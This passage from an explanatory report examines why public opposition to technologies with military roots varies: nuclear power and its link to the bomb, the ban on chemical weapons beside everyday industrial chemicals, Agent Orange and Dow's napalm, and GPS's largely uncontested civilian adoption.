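The bomb could still have influenced answers like "death" without anyone mentioning it. But a toxic chemical dump would probably also make people think of death and pollution, and the study didn't include one for comparison. A repository is also a poor substitute for a power station, since it stores waste and generates no electricity. A 2015 study cited by de Kirby and Nordhaus used nuclear energy as the prompt, and "war" and "bomb" were among the most frequent answers. However, positive associations with nuclear energy are almost as common as negative ones, and this was also true during decades when overall support was weak.

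The name itself also affects support for nuclear power. In an experiment by Ahmed Abdulla and colleagues, people chose a mix of energy sources that would cut carbon emissions. Some saw each source's name and its calculated risks, while others saw only the risks. Those who saw the names included 40 per cent less nuclear power. The difference is a measure of stigma, but it cannot show whether people were thinking of Hiroshima, Chernobyl or buried waste.

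### Do messages about bombs change opinion of reactors?

An experiment can test the link more directly than word association. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group different information, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups can be attributed to the information rather than to the kind of people in them.

Baron and Herzog (2020) ran two survey experiments in the United States, reported in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*. The first, with a nationally representative sample of 904 people, found that attitudes to civilian and military nuclear technology were related. The second gave 1,003 people persuasive information about either nuclear energy or nuclear weapons and found that it changed their opinion of the other.

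This is the best evidence that the bomb can affect support for reactors. Baron and Herzog tentatively suggest that attitudes to weapons may drive attitudes to energy, but they describe the second experiment as exploratory. The effect also ran in both directions, which complicates the idea that horror at the bomb simply spread to reactors. Some people may hold one general opinion of "nuclear" things, which a message about either technology can change.

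The experiments also took place about 75 years after Hiroshima, with people who had heard about both technologies all their lives. They show that the connection exists now, but not that it caused the fall in support in the 1970s or how long the effect of a message lasts.

Jonathon Baron followed this up in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes* (2022). "Dynamic constraint" is political scientists' term for a change in one opinion causing a change in a related one. Baron argues that advocates and opponents of nuclear power have long tried to win support by changing how closely the public associates it with weapons. Atoms for Peace, for example, was meant to separate the two. His new experiment, which adapted over several stages as results came in, again found that messages about either technology could affect attitudes to the other.

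Other research suggests that changing people's opinion on one issue does not necessarily change their opinion on a related one. Coppock and Green (2022) found this in survey experiments on members of the public and political elites, even among people with consistent sets of opinions. If this is the general rule, nuclear technology may be an exception, perhaps because the word "nuclear" covers both weapons and power.

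Part of this dispute is about method. A message about weapons might lower support for reactors by mentioning radiation, without changing what anyone thinks of weapons. An experiment would then show that the message worked but not how. Baron builds formal causal models to deal with this problem and argues that an earlier version of Coppock and Green's analysis was too pessimistic about solving it. How the message works matters for deciding whether hostility to the bomb itself causes opposition to power stations, but it hardly matters to someone planning an advertising campaign, who only needs to know that the message works.

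Worrying that civilian fuel could end up in weapons is different from picturing Hiroshima, and it seems to affect opinion less than other concerns do. An analysis published by Innovation News Network found that concern about people diverting spent fuel to make weapons was a weaker predictor of support for nuclear energy than other worries.

The period after the September 2001 attacks, which included the alarm about Iraqi weapons, also offers a rough test of whether fear of nuclear weapons spreads easily to reactors. Pollsters asked more questions about nuclear energy then than at any other time between 1973 and 2015, according to de Kirby and Nordhaus. If the fear spread easily, opposition to nuclear power should have grown. Opposition to building a plant in the respondent's own area instead fell slightly, from 63 per cent in March 2001 to 59 per cent in March 2004 (Gallup, 2026), though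 energy prices were also rising.

### Cost, siting and distrust

Cost did more to stop American reactors than to change public opinion of them. Utilities began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. Builders worked on one-off designs while regulations changed, and delays made the plants more expensive. De Kirby and Nordhaus describe an industry so weak after Three Mile Island that it was an easy target for opponents. A falling number of reactors is therefore poor evidence of a backlash by itself, since many projects would have failed even with public support.

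Siting disputes are better evidence, and the one over the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, was among the fiercest. In the 1989 surveys that Slovic and colleagues describe, 69 per cent of Nevadans said they would vote against the repository and 14 per cent for it. By March 1991 opposition had reached 80 per cent. The state legislature made it illegal to store high-level waste in Nevada, and nearly three-quarters of residents wanted the state to keep fighting the repository even if that meant turning down federal benefits.

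Many of the objections were about fairness. Seventy-six per cent of people in the national survey thought that a state producing no high-level waste should not have to take everyone else's. When asked how close they would be willing to live to different facilities, people gave a median answer of 200 miles for a nuclear waste repository, twice the distance for a chemical-waste landfill. The distances for nuclear power stations, oil refineries and pesticide factories were all between a third and an eighth of the distance for the repository. Fear of the bomb cannot explain why people would live closer to a nuclear power station than to a chemical landfill.

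Weapons did damage trust in another way, through the US Department of Energy, which had taken over much of the Atomic Energy Commission's work. The department was responsible for both the repository and the factories that made nuclear weapons. Those factories had leaked waste for decades, and cleaning them up was expected to cost more than $150 billion. In 1990 Americans also learned that the Hanford weapons plant in Washington State had released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s. About 68 per cent of respondents in the national survey disagreed that the department would promptly disclose an accident in its waste programme.

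The US Department of Energy had hidden serious pollution under the cover of weapons work, then asked to be trusted with civilian waste. Nevadans trusted their governor most, and the department, the nuclear safety regulator and Congress least.

Distrust of this kind may last longer among some groups than others. De Kirby and Nordhaus advise supporters of nuclear power trying to persuade people with egalitarian values not to centre the discussion on the military, government scientists or national laboratories, and not to call reactors a "fleet". They base this advice on studies of values rather than a test of those words. It suggests that a military origin can put people off a technology by associating it with authority, even if they do not fear an explosion.

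### Medicine, scanners and irradiated food

Other technologies use the same science as reactors but don't generate electricity. Comparing public reactions to them helps to separate the effects of the bomb, radiation and the word "nuclear".

| Use | How it works | Who decides to use it | American reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Splits uranium to make heat | Utilities and governments | Majority support, then division, then recovery |
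| Nuclear medicine | Puts a small amount of radioactive material in the body for a scan or treatment | Patient and doctor | Little opposition |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | Uses magnets and radio waves to detect hydrogen nuclei | Patient and doctor | Little opposition, after a change of name |
| Food irradiation | Kills germs and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electrons | Food companies and shoppers | Campaigns against it, limited sales |

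Nuclear medicine has close links to the bomb. In 1946 a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built for the wartime bomb project, began supplying radioactive material to hospitals and laboratories. The most widely used tracer today, technetium-99m, comes from material made in reactors, and for decades producers made it from highly enriched uranium that could also be used in weapons. Patients still have the scans, even though the field kept the word "nuclear" in its name.

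The closest survey evidence is that people have little dread of X-rays, which also expose them to radiation. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) attributes the contrast with nuclear power partly to people's trust in those who manage a technology and partly to the direct personal benefit. A patient with a suspected tumour gets a diagnosis from a doctor, whereas a household near a reactor gets the same electricity as one 200 miles away.

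Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) involves no radioactivity. The scanner lines up the nuclei of hydrogen atoms in the body with a strong magnet, disturbs them with radio waves and detects the signal they give off. Scientists called the technique nuclear magnetic resonance, and laboratories still do, but hospitals dropped "nuclear" in the 1980s. The usual explanation is that doctors expected the word to frighten patients. Some doctors also wanted to distinguish the scanners from nuclear medicine, which was a separate department.

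The change of name from NMR to MRI, a famous example of nuclear stigma, is evidence only of what doctors feared. Nobody knows how many patients would have refused an "NMR scan". The acceptance of nuclear medicine, which kept the word "nuclear" and does use radioactive material, suggests that few would have.

Food irradiation is the strongest sign that nuclear stigma spreads beyond reactors. The US Army studied it from the 1950s as a way to feed troops without refrigeration, so its origins are military as well as nuclear. The process does not make food radioactive. Regulators allowed irradiated bacon in 1963, withdrew permission in 1968 because of doubts about the Army's data, and approved poultry in 1990 and red meat in 1997. In the late 1980s, consumer groups campaigned against irradiated food, and Maine, New York and New Jersey restricted its sale. American companies now irradiate mainly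 spices, and smaller amounts of fruit and meat.

Irradiated food cannot melt down like a nuclear plant, and shoppers can refuse it individually, yet it met more resistance than nuclear medicine. One likely reason is that shoppers cannot see that a treated chicken has fewer bacteria, and can buy an untreated one instead. Labels must state that the food was treated with radiation, which draws attention to the risk but not the benefit. But poor sales are hard to interpret because many shops don't stock irradiated food, and the campaigns came soon after Chernobyl, so people who avoided it may have been thinking of reactors rather than bombs.

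### Why support recovered

Support has risen in every major series since about 2020, but the polls disagree about how far.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2025 | Use of nuclear energy for electricity | 61% in favour, 35% opposed |
| Pew, April–May 2025 | More nuclear power plants | 59% in favour, up from 43% in 2020 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | National emphasis on nuclear power | 46% want more, 25% less, 26% the same |
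| Gallup, March 2026 | A plant in your area | 45% in favour, 53% opposed |
| Bisconti, May 2026 | Use of nuclear energy for electricity | 77% in favour, 23% opposed |

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* put support one point below its 2010 peak. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) based its finding on a survey of 5,085 adults. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that demand for more emphasis on nuclear power was the highest since Gallup first asked in 2013. Most people still did not want a plant nearby, though opposition was ten points lower than in 2001.

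The highest figure comes from the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026), which questioned 1,016 people from an online panel. The nuclear industry's trade body, now called the Nuclear Energy Institute, set up this polling programme, whose results go back to 1983. Industry sponsorship does not make the figure wrong, but the industry's polls have long produced higher figures than others. De Kirby and Nordhaus note that Gallup got much lower results even when it asked the same question.

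Part of the gap probably comes from how the polls record uncertainty. Bisconti's two figures add up to 100 per cent, so nobody appears as undecided, and 65 per cent of the sample only "somewhat" favoured or opposed nuclear energy. Only 5 per cent were strongly opposed, compared with 15 per cent in Gallup's 2025 poll. Bisconti describes most of the public as fence-sitters whose opinions can change.

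An earlier Bisconti survey, in 2025, showed how changeable opinion on nuclear power can be. After participants saw a graph showing that nuclear plants run closer to full power than hydroelectric, wind or solar plants, the share strongly in favour rose from 29 to 44 per cent and the share opposed fell from 28 to 15 per cent. There was no comparison group, and people answered immediately after seeing the graph, so the lasting effect is probably much smaller. Eight written messages tested in 2026 raised strong support by only three percentage points.

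The recovery in support for nuclear power has several plausible causes, but none fits all the figures. Worry about energy has the longest history of these. In the 2026 Bisconti survey, 44 per cent of people who thought energy was a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, against 20 per cent of everyone else. Gallup suggests that high inflation since 2021 may have helped. But in its own polls, the share of Americans worrying "a great deal" about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025, while support for nuclear power kept rising.

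Climate change is the reason supporters give most often. In the Pew Research Center survey, 40 per cent of those who wanted more plants mentioned clean or low-carbon energy and 10 per cent mentioned reliability. However, the analysis on Innovation News Network found that reliability was the benefit that best predicted support, and that climate benefits had little or no effect once other benefits and risks were taken into account. People may give the reason that sounds best rather than the one that most affects their support. Climate concern also does not easily explain why support rose by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2020 and 2025.

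Political leaders in both parties changed their positions. Bisconti (2021), in *Support for nuclear energy grows with climate change concerns*, attributed the early recovery in public support partly to endorsements by leading Democrats, along with climate change and energy supply problems. President Trump later signed four executive orders to expand nuclear capacity, and technology companies began looking to reactors, including the undamaged one at Three Mile Island, to power data centres. If division among elites weakened public support in the 1970s, greater agreement among them could strengthen it now.

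Fear of nuclear war returned after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hinted at using nuclear weapons and occupied Europe's largest nuclear power station, but American support for nuclear power rose over the same period. When Pew asked opponents of nuclear power in 2025 to explain their view in their own words, 44 per cent mentioned safety, 14 per cent toxic waste and 14 per cent the environment in general. Pew did not list weapons among the reasons.

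## Why are war gases banned while related chemicals are in daily use?

Almost every government has outlawed chemical weapons, yet closely related chemicals are in daily use. Waterworks kill germs with chlorine. Factories make mattress foam using phosgene, which killed more soldiers than any other gas in the First World War. Part of the explanation is legal, because the treaty against chemical weapons bans the use of any poison as a weapon, whatever the substance. The rest of the explanation is how people come into contact with each chemical in peacetime.

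### Gas in the First World War

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. Chlorine forms acids in the lungs, which then fill with fluid. The defenders fled and left a gap several kilometres wide, but the German commanders had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Soldiers were soon breathing through wet cloth, and armies issued masks within months. When Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, some of it drifted back over British troops.

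Germany began using phosgene in December 1915. It was harder to notice than chlorine, and a man who breathed it could feel well for hours before his lungs failed. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters the skin, eyes and airways, so a mask gave only partial protection. It also stayed on the ground for days.

Gas is usually estimated to have killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly one in a hundred of the military deaths. About 2 per cent of American gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter of Americans hit by other weapons. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1925 that gas was therefore the more humane weapon.

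Messages that American officials collected from the public for the Washington disarmament conference of 1921–22 showed more than 366,000 people in favour of abolishing chemical warfare and 19 in favour of keeping it with restrictions. Campaigners had organised many of the messages, so the count was not a representative poll, but the lack of support for gas is still striking. Soldiers often could not see the gas or control their exposure to it, and later risk surveys linked a lack of control to dread.

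### From a ban on use to a ban on purposes

Governments made the first rule against gas at The Hague in 1899, before the first gas attack. They promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany could claim that it had kept this promise at Ypres because it released the gas from cylinders, not projectiles.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poisonous gases in war, however an army delivered them. But governments could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it against an enemy that used it first. In the United States, the army's chemical branch, the chemical industry and veterans' groups campaigned against the protocol in 1926, and the Senate did not approve it until 1974.

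The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans making and keeping the weapons. Its members, now 193 states, must destroy their stocks under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They finished destroying all declared stocks in July 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to ban chemical weapons without closing the chemical industry. Article II, as published by the OPCW, defines every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and law enforcement.

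Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical's legality depends on its intended use, so a tonne of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when dropped from a helicopter in cylinders. The quantity must also fit the purpose. A laboratory can hold a few grams of nerve agent to test protective clothing, but it could not justify a warehouse full. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what governments must declare and inspectors check.

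A recent case shows how wide the definition of a chemical weapon is. In February 2026 five European governments said that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. Chemists had studied this South American frog toxin as a possible painkiller. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

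### Why gas became taboo

A weapon is taboo when states and publics treat the rule against using it as a moral limit, whatever its military usefulness. The best-known account of the taboo on gas, by the political scientist Richard Price, traces it to historical accidents more than to anything uniquely terrible about gas.

Many weapons that people first condemned, including the crossbow and the submarine, later became ordinary. Gas did not, Price argues, partly because governments had promised in 1899 not to use gas shells. They gave up little, since no army had such shells, but the promise let critics accuse Germany in 1915 of breaking an existing rule. In the 1920s both opponents of gas and the chemical industry's lobbyists exaggerated its power to destroy whole cities, which deepened the horror.

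Countries that later used gas usually hid or denied it, which strengthened the taboo by helping to mark gas as something no respectable state used. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, the American history programme BackStory, which interviewed Price, contrasts gas with aerial bombing, whose civilian victims became a familiar sight during the twentieth century.

Another view is that armies gave up gas because it was not very useful. Masks cut deaths, the wind could change, and contaminated ground slowed the attackers as well as the defenders. If so, generals lost little by agreeing to a ban. Later use partly fits this view, because gas has mostly harmed people who had little protection and could not retaliate. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, and Iraq against the Kurds of Halabja in 1988.

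Fear of retaliation may also explain why European armies did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, but Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that this fear is not a sufficient explanation. The war in the Pacific supports their argument. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas, and gas would probably have worked well against soldiers in caves and tunnels. American planners studied using it, but the United States did not do so.

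American public opposition to gas warfare was weaker than the word "taboo" implies. In a Gallup poll of June 1945, about 40 per cent favoured using gas against the Japanese if it would reduce American casualties, and 49 per cent opposed it. At the time, the rule against gas seems to have restrained leaders more than it restrained the public.

Low military value explains why armies accepted the ban, but not why foreign governments reacted so differently to gas than to shells in Syria's civil war. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed roughly 1,400 people. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that the attack moved other governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

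Price argued in *Taboo or not taboo* (2013) that the attack had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied using gas and Syria then joined the convention. This was too hopeful about Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons after inspectors had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026).

### The ban in 2025 and 2026

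The war in Ukraine is now the main test of the ban. Ukraine says Russian forces have used tear gas and other toxic chemicals about 14,000 times since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of those cases. In the alleged method, which dates from the First World War, troops throw gas grenades into a shelter and then use conventional weapons on the soldiers who come out (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). Gas evidently has some military use against a dug-in enemy, which counts against the view that armies gave it up only because it was useless.

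Outside laboratories have confirmed only part of the accusation that Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops. They found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a trench attacked in September 2024, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The conclusion that Russia dropped the grenade comes from Ukraine's own inquiry, which Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls the first to link CS to the Russian military.

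Russia denies the charge. In July 2026 its envoy to the OPCW accused Ukraine of firing chloropicrin in January and April of that year, according to *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026), a report on a Russian state news site. Chloropicrin is a choking gas of the First World War. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

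Other accusations are at an earlier stage. The OPCW's head said in March 2026 that the organisation could not act on its own initiative over alleged use in Sudan's civil war, and that nobody had sent it a sufficiently substantiated request. *Yemen investigating 'toxic substances' allegedly used by Houthis in Taiz* (The National, 2026) reports that government forces described civilians suffocating and losing consciousness. *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (Oman's Foreign Ministry, 2025) reports that a group of 23 countries accused Israeli forces of using chemical materials and riot-control agents against Palestinian civilians.

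Syria has moved the other way since Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared weapons there, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Koblentz warns that the United States has halted its funding for such work.

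Governments still deny using gas, which suggests that admitting it would harm them in some way. But the denials are becoming more frequent, and states that hide their use of tear gas grenades because of the taboo may still keep using them.

### What happened to the chemicals in peacetime

In *War and nature* (2001), the historian Edmund Russell traces the links between killing people and killing insects in the United States from the First World War to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about the damage that pesticides do to wildlife. *Beating Swords into Plowshares, Poison Gas into Pesticides*, a review of Russell's book in *In These Times*, describes chemical warfare and chemical insecticides as rising together.

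Military use could even make a chemical popular. According to Kirkus Reviews, Russell found that the army's need to fight typhus and malaria fed Americans' enthusiasm for the insecticide DDT. The public first knew it as something that had saved soldiers' lives. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972 because of its effects on wildlife and possible effects on human health.

Another review, *Edmund Russell. War and Nature* (2002), credits Russell's book with connecting the growing use of chemicals in war and peace to the general backlash against technology from the mid-1960s. Carson told readers that insecticides had come out of research on chemical weapons. But her main evidence concerned dead birds and poisoned streams, and it would have been just as damaging to an insecticide with no military past.

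Disputes over the civilian relatives of war gases have mostly been about harm in peacetime.

| Chemical | Use in war | Civilian use | Main civilian dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Ypres, 1915; Syria, 2010s | Disinfecting water, making plastics | By-products in drinking water |
| Phosgene | From 1915 | Making foam and plastics | Leaks from factories |
| Chloropicrin | First World War | Treating soil before planting | Fumes reaching farm workers and neighbours |
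| Organophosphates | Nerve agents such as sarin | Insecticides | Poisoned farm workers, effects on children |
| Nitrogen mustard | Stockpiled in the Second World War | Chemotherapy | Side effects, but little public opposition |
| CS | Vietnam, Ukraine | Police crowd control | Use against demonstrators |

Cities were already adding chlorine to drinking water before it became a weapon in 1915, and typhoid deaths fell sharply in those cities. When chemists found in the 1970s that chlorine reacts with plant matter in water to form compounds that may cause cancer, American regulators limited those compounds but continued to allow chlorination. Assad's forces later dropped chlorine on Syrian towns, but this did not lead to a campaign against chlorinated water elsewhere.

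Nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon related to mustard gas, became a medicine during the Second World War. Doctors had noticed that mustard gas destroyed the white blood cells of its victims. In August 1942 doctors at Yale gave nitrogen mustard to a man with advanced lymphoma, a cancer of those cells. His tumours shrank within days, but they grew back and he died that December. The drug attaches to DNA and stops cells from dividing, so it harms fast-dividing cells most.

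Wartime secrecy delayed publication of the first trials of nitrogen mustard as a cancer treatment until 1946. American regulators approved the drug in 1949, and doctors still use drugs derived from it. As in nuclear medicine, the patient who takes the risk also hopes to benefit. Nitrogen mustard itself is on the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest schedule, alongside sarin.

Organophosphate insecticides have met more opposition. They work in the same way as nerve agents, by blocking an enzyme that switches off nerve signals, so the muscles keep contracting until the animal can't breathe. Research on these compounds has passed from weapons to farming and from farming to weapons. In the 1950s a British company sold an organophosphate called amiton to farmers but withdrew it because it was too poisonous, and it became the first of the V-series nerve agents.

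These insecticides poison large numbers of farm workers, mainly in poorer countries. American regulators ended most household uses of one of these insecticides, chlorpyrifos, from 2000 because of evidence that small doses might harm children's brains. Chloropicrin has met more local opposition. In California, where strawberry growers use it to treat soil, the state responded to complaints about drifting fumes in 2015 by requiring wider buffer zones around fields. In both disputes, the people at risk had little control over their exposure.

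Tear gas is the exception to the pattern of banning chemical weapons while accepting related civilian chemicals, because its civilian use is also against people. Police forces adopted it after the First World War, with encouragement from the US Army's chemical branch. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare but allows it for domestic riot control. One reason for the wartime ban is that soldiers under attack cannot tell tear gas from deadlier gases and might retaliate with a worse weapon. Opposition grows when police use it on crowds that the public sympathises with, as in 2020, when several American cities restricted it after the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

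### Agent Orange and 2,4,5-T

The Vietnam War helped turn Americans against one farm chemical, the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. Scientists had developed it and another weedkiller, 2,4-D, during the Second World War, partly to destroy enemy crops, and American farmers bought both in large amounts afterwards. Agent Orange was a half-and-half mixture of the two. Between 1962 and 1971, US forces sprayed it and other herbicides over South Vietnam to strip forests and kill crops.

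American scientists were petitioning against the spraying of herbicides in Vietnam by the mid-1960s, but one of those herbicides, 2,4,5-T, remained in ordinary use in the United States. A study for the National Cancer Institute, made public in 1969, showed that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in laboratory animals. Much of the harm came from dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant that formed during manufacture.

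Restrictions then followed in stages:

- In April 1970 the government suspended the use of 2,4,5-T around homes and on water, and moved to end its use on food crops. The Pentagon suspended Agent Orange on the same day.
- In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended its use on forests, pastures and land beside roads and power lines, citing a study of miscarriages in Oregon that other scientists criticised.
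- In 1983 Dow Chemical, its main defender, gave up the legal fight.
- In 1985 the agency cancelled the remaining uses, including rice.

If the Vietnam War had been the main reason for banning the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, 2,4-D should have been banned too, because it made up the other half of Agent Orange. Farmers and gardeners still use 2,4-D widely, and in 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected a petition to ban it. 2,4-D did not have the same dioxin contamination, which suggests that toxicity was the main reason for the ban on 2,4,5-T.

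The war probably brought the first restrictions forward, since it gave scientists a reason to examine the herbicides and journalists and senators a reason to ask what Americans were spraying at home. The slow pace of the later restrictions looks less like a reaction to Vietnam, which was over for American troops by 1973. By the time the last uses ended, dioxin had a frightening reputation of its own. A factory accident had contaminated the Italian town of Seveso in 1976, and in 1983 the US government had agreed to buy out Times Beach, Missouri, where a contractor had sprayed the roads with contaminated oil.

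### Dow and napalm

The best-known campaign against a company over a weapon targeted Dow, which made napalm for the US Air Force from 1965. Napalm is a jellied petrol that sticks to whatever it burns. It is not a chemical weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it harms people through heat rather than poison, but photographs of burned Vietnamese children gave it a similar reputation.

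Protests began in 1966 and spread to dozens of universities, where students tried to stop Dow's recruiters from holding interviews. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police with clubs cleared a building and injured dozens of people. Some campaigners also called for a boycott of Saran Wrap, Dow's plastic food wrapping.

The campaign made Dow notorious but did little measurable damage to its business. Napalm brought in less than 0.5 per cent of Dow's sales, and total sales kept growing. Dow sold most of its products to other companies, so few of the people angry with it could boycott it. The company said it could still recruit the graduates it needed.

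A doctors' group that owned Dow shares asked for a shareholder vote on ending napalm sales. Dow refused, and the group went to court. Dow eventually allowed a vote in May 1971, and less than 3 per cent of voting shareholders supported the proposal. By then Dow had already stopped making napalm, having lost the contract to a lower bidder in 1969.

The damage to Dow's name is harder to measure and may have lasted longer. In 1985 the company began a costly advertising campaign, "Dow lets you do great things", which presented it as a place where idealistic young people would want to work. Dow had to live down Agent Orange as well as napalm. In 1984 it and six other manufacturers had agreed to pay $180 million to settle a lawsuit by veterans exposed to Agent Orange.

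Public anger over napalm was also directed at Dow rather than at polystyrene, which the company made and used to thicken its napalm. Polystyrene went on to become one of the most common packaging plastics. Campaigners who later opposed polystyrene cups and boxes objected to litter and to the gases manufacturers used to make the foam.

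## Why did GPS meet so little opposition?

GPS is more closely tied to war today than chlorine or nuclear power stations are. The US Space Force runs the satellites, and American forces use them to guide bombs and missiles. Yet hardly anyone has protested against GPS, refused to use it or campaigned for a law against it, partly because of the way the system works.

### A one-way signal

About 30 GPS satellites circle the Earth at a height of roughly 20,000 kilometres. Each carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a receiver, such as the chip in a phone, can use the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite.

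The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of a millionth of a second changes the distance by 300 metres. For each satellite *i*, the receiver therefore measures:

*c* × *delay<sub>i</sub>* = *distance<sub>i</sub>* + (*c* × *b*)

Here *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver needs signals from at least four satellites because there are four unknowns, its three coordinates and *b*.

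A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the US military, which operates them, cannot tell from them who is using GPS or where. *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (McLaughlin, 1997), a research paper by a serving American officer, describes the military advantages of this design. A receiver that transmitted could reveal a soldier's position to the enemy, and a one-way system can serve any number of users at once. Phones do give away people's locations, but this happens when an app sends the position calculated from the satellite signals over the mobile network.

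GPS also has few of the qualities that make people dread a hazard. Its signal is far weaker than a local radio station's, and almost nobody lives beside its equipment. People who dislike it can turn it off on their phones, but they still depend on it indirectly because phone networks and electricity grids use its clocks.

### Civilian access before 1983

According to a popular account, civilians got GPS because a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September 1983. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace, and 269 people were killed (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*). Two weeks later the White House promised GPS to civilian aircraft. NATO's *Military inventions that we use every day* repeats the story that this decision released a system previously limited to the US military and selected allies.

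The plan to give civilians access was at least ten years older. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the April 1973 memo in which William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, set up the GPS programme. Clements wrote that designers of the satellites' equipment should consider the needs of civilian users. A July 1974 management plan described a signal "in the clear to both the military and civil user", alongside a more precise one for the military.

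Before GPS, the Navy had already opened a military satellite navigation system to civilians. The system, Transit, helped missile submarines fix their position. The Navy had coded its signals to keep others out but released the codes in 1967 under civilian pressure. By 1983 only 800 of Transit's nearly 39,000 users were military. McLaughlin argues that the designers of GPS planned for civilians from the start by giving the system two codes.

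In April 1981 the Defense Department announced in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that it would offer civilians worldwide an accuracy of about 200 metres once the system was ready, and would review the figure every year. Sources disagree about when civilians could first buy a receiver. McLaughlin dates the first one to 1984 and says it cost $150,000 and took two people to carry, while GPS Declassified's *Richard Debunks GPS Myth on History Rage Podcast* puts receivers on the market at least a year before the airliner was lost.

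In 1983, President Reagan made a little-known policy public by promising that civilian aircraft could use GPS once the system worked. The United States did not promise free service until 1991, when it told the International Civil Aviation Organization that it would charge users nothing for at least ten years.

The destruction of flight 007 was a focusing event, like the accident at Three Mile Island, but it favoured the technology. A military system was presented to the public as a way to save airline passengers. It is doubtful that GPS would have saved the passengers on flight 007, because the aircraft already carried a navigation system that could have kept it on course. International investigators concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading instead.

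### Users who wanted more accuracy

Civilian users and the Pentagon quarrelled mainly over how accurate the civilian signal should be. Under a policy called selective availability, the military added errors that limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres, so that enemies could not use the signal to aim weapons.

Civilians found a way round the errors that the US military deliberately added to the civilian GPS signal. A receiver at a precisely known spot can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. Some companies claimed that this method, differential GPS, was accurate to about 45 centimetres. The US Department of Transportation also offered ships and aircraft corrections that removed the errors the military had added.

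The Pentagon also gained from the civilian market. It was short of receivers before the Gulf War of 1991, so it bought more than 10,000 commercial ones, then switched off selective availability during the fighting so that they would give its troops accurate positions. In 1975 analysts had expected military receivers to cost about $25,000 each. By 1993 the Pentagon was paying under $1,565, partly because electronics had become cheaper and partly because civilian sales had spread the production costs.

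On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced that the United States would stop deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals at midnight, which would make civilian GPS up to ten times more accurate (Clinton, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). He said the change would have little effect on national security because the United States could now deny the signal to a particular region instead. GPS then had more than 4 million users worldwide (White House, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, 2000).

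The timing made some people suspicious. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected theories from the internet, including that Clinton wanted to undercut Europe's rival system or help Vice President Al Gore win the presidency. Even these theories concerned the motive for giving the public a better signal.

### Attacks on the satellites

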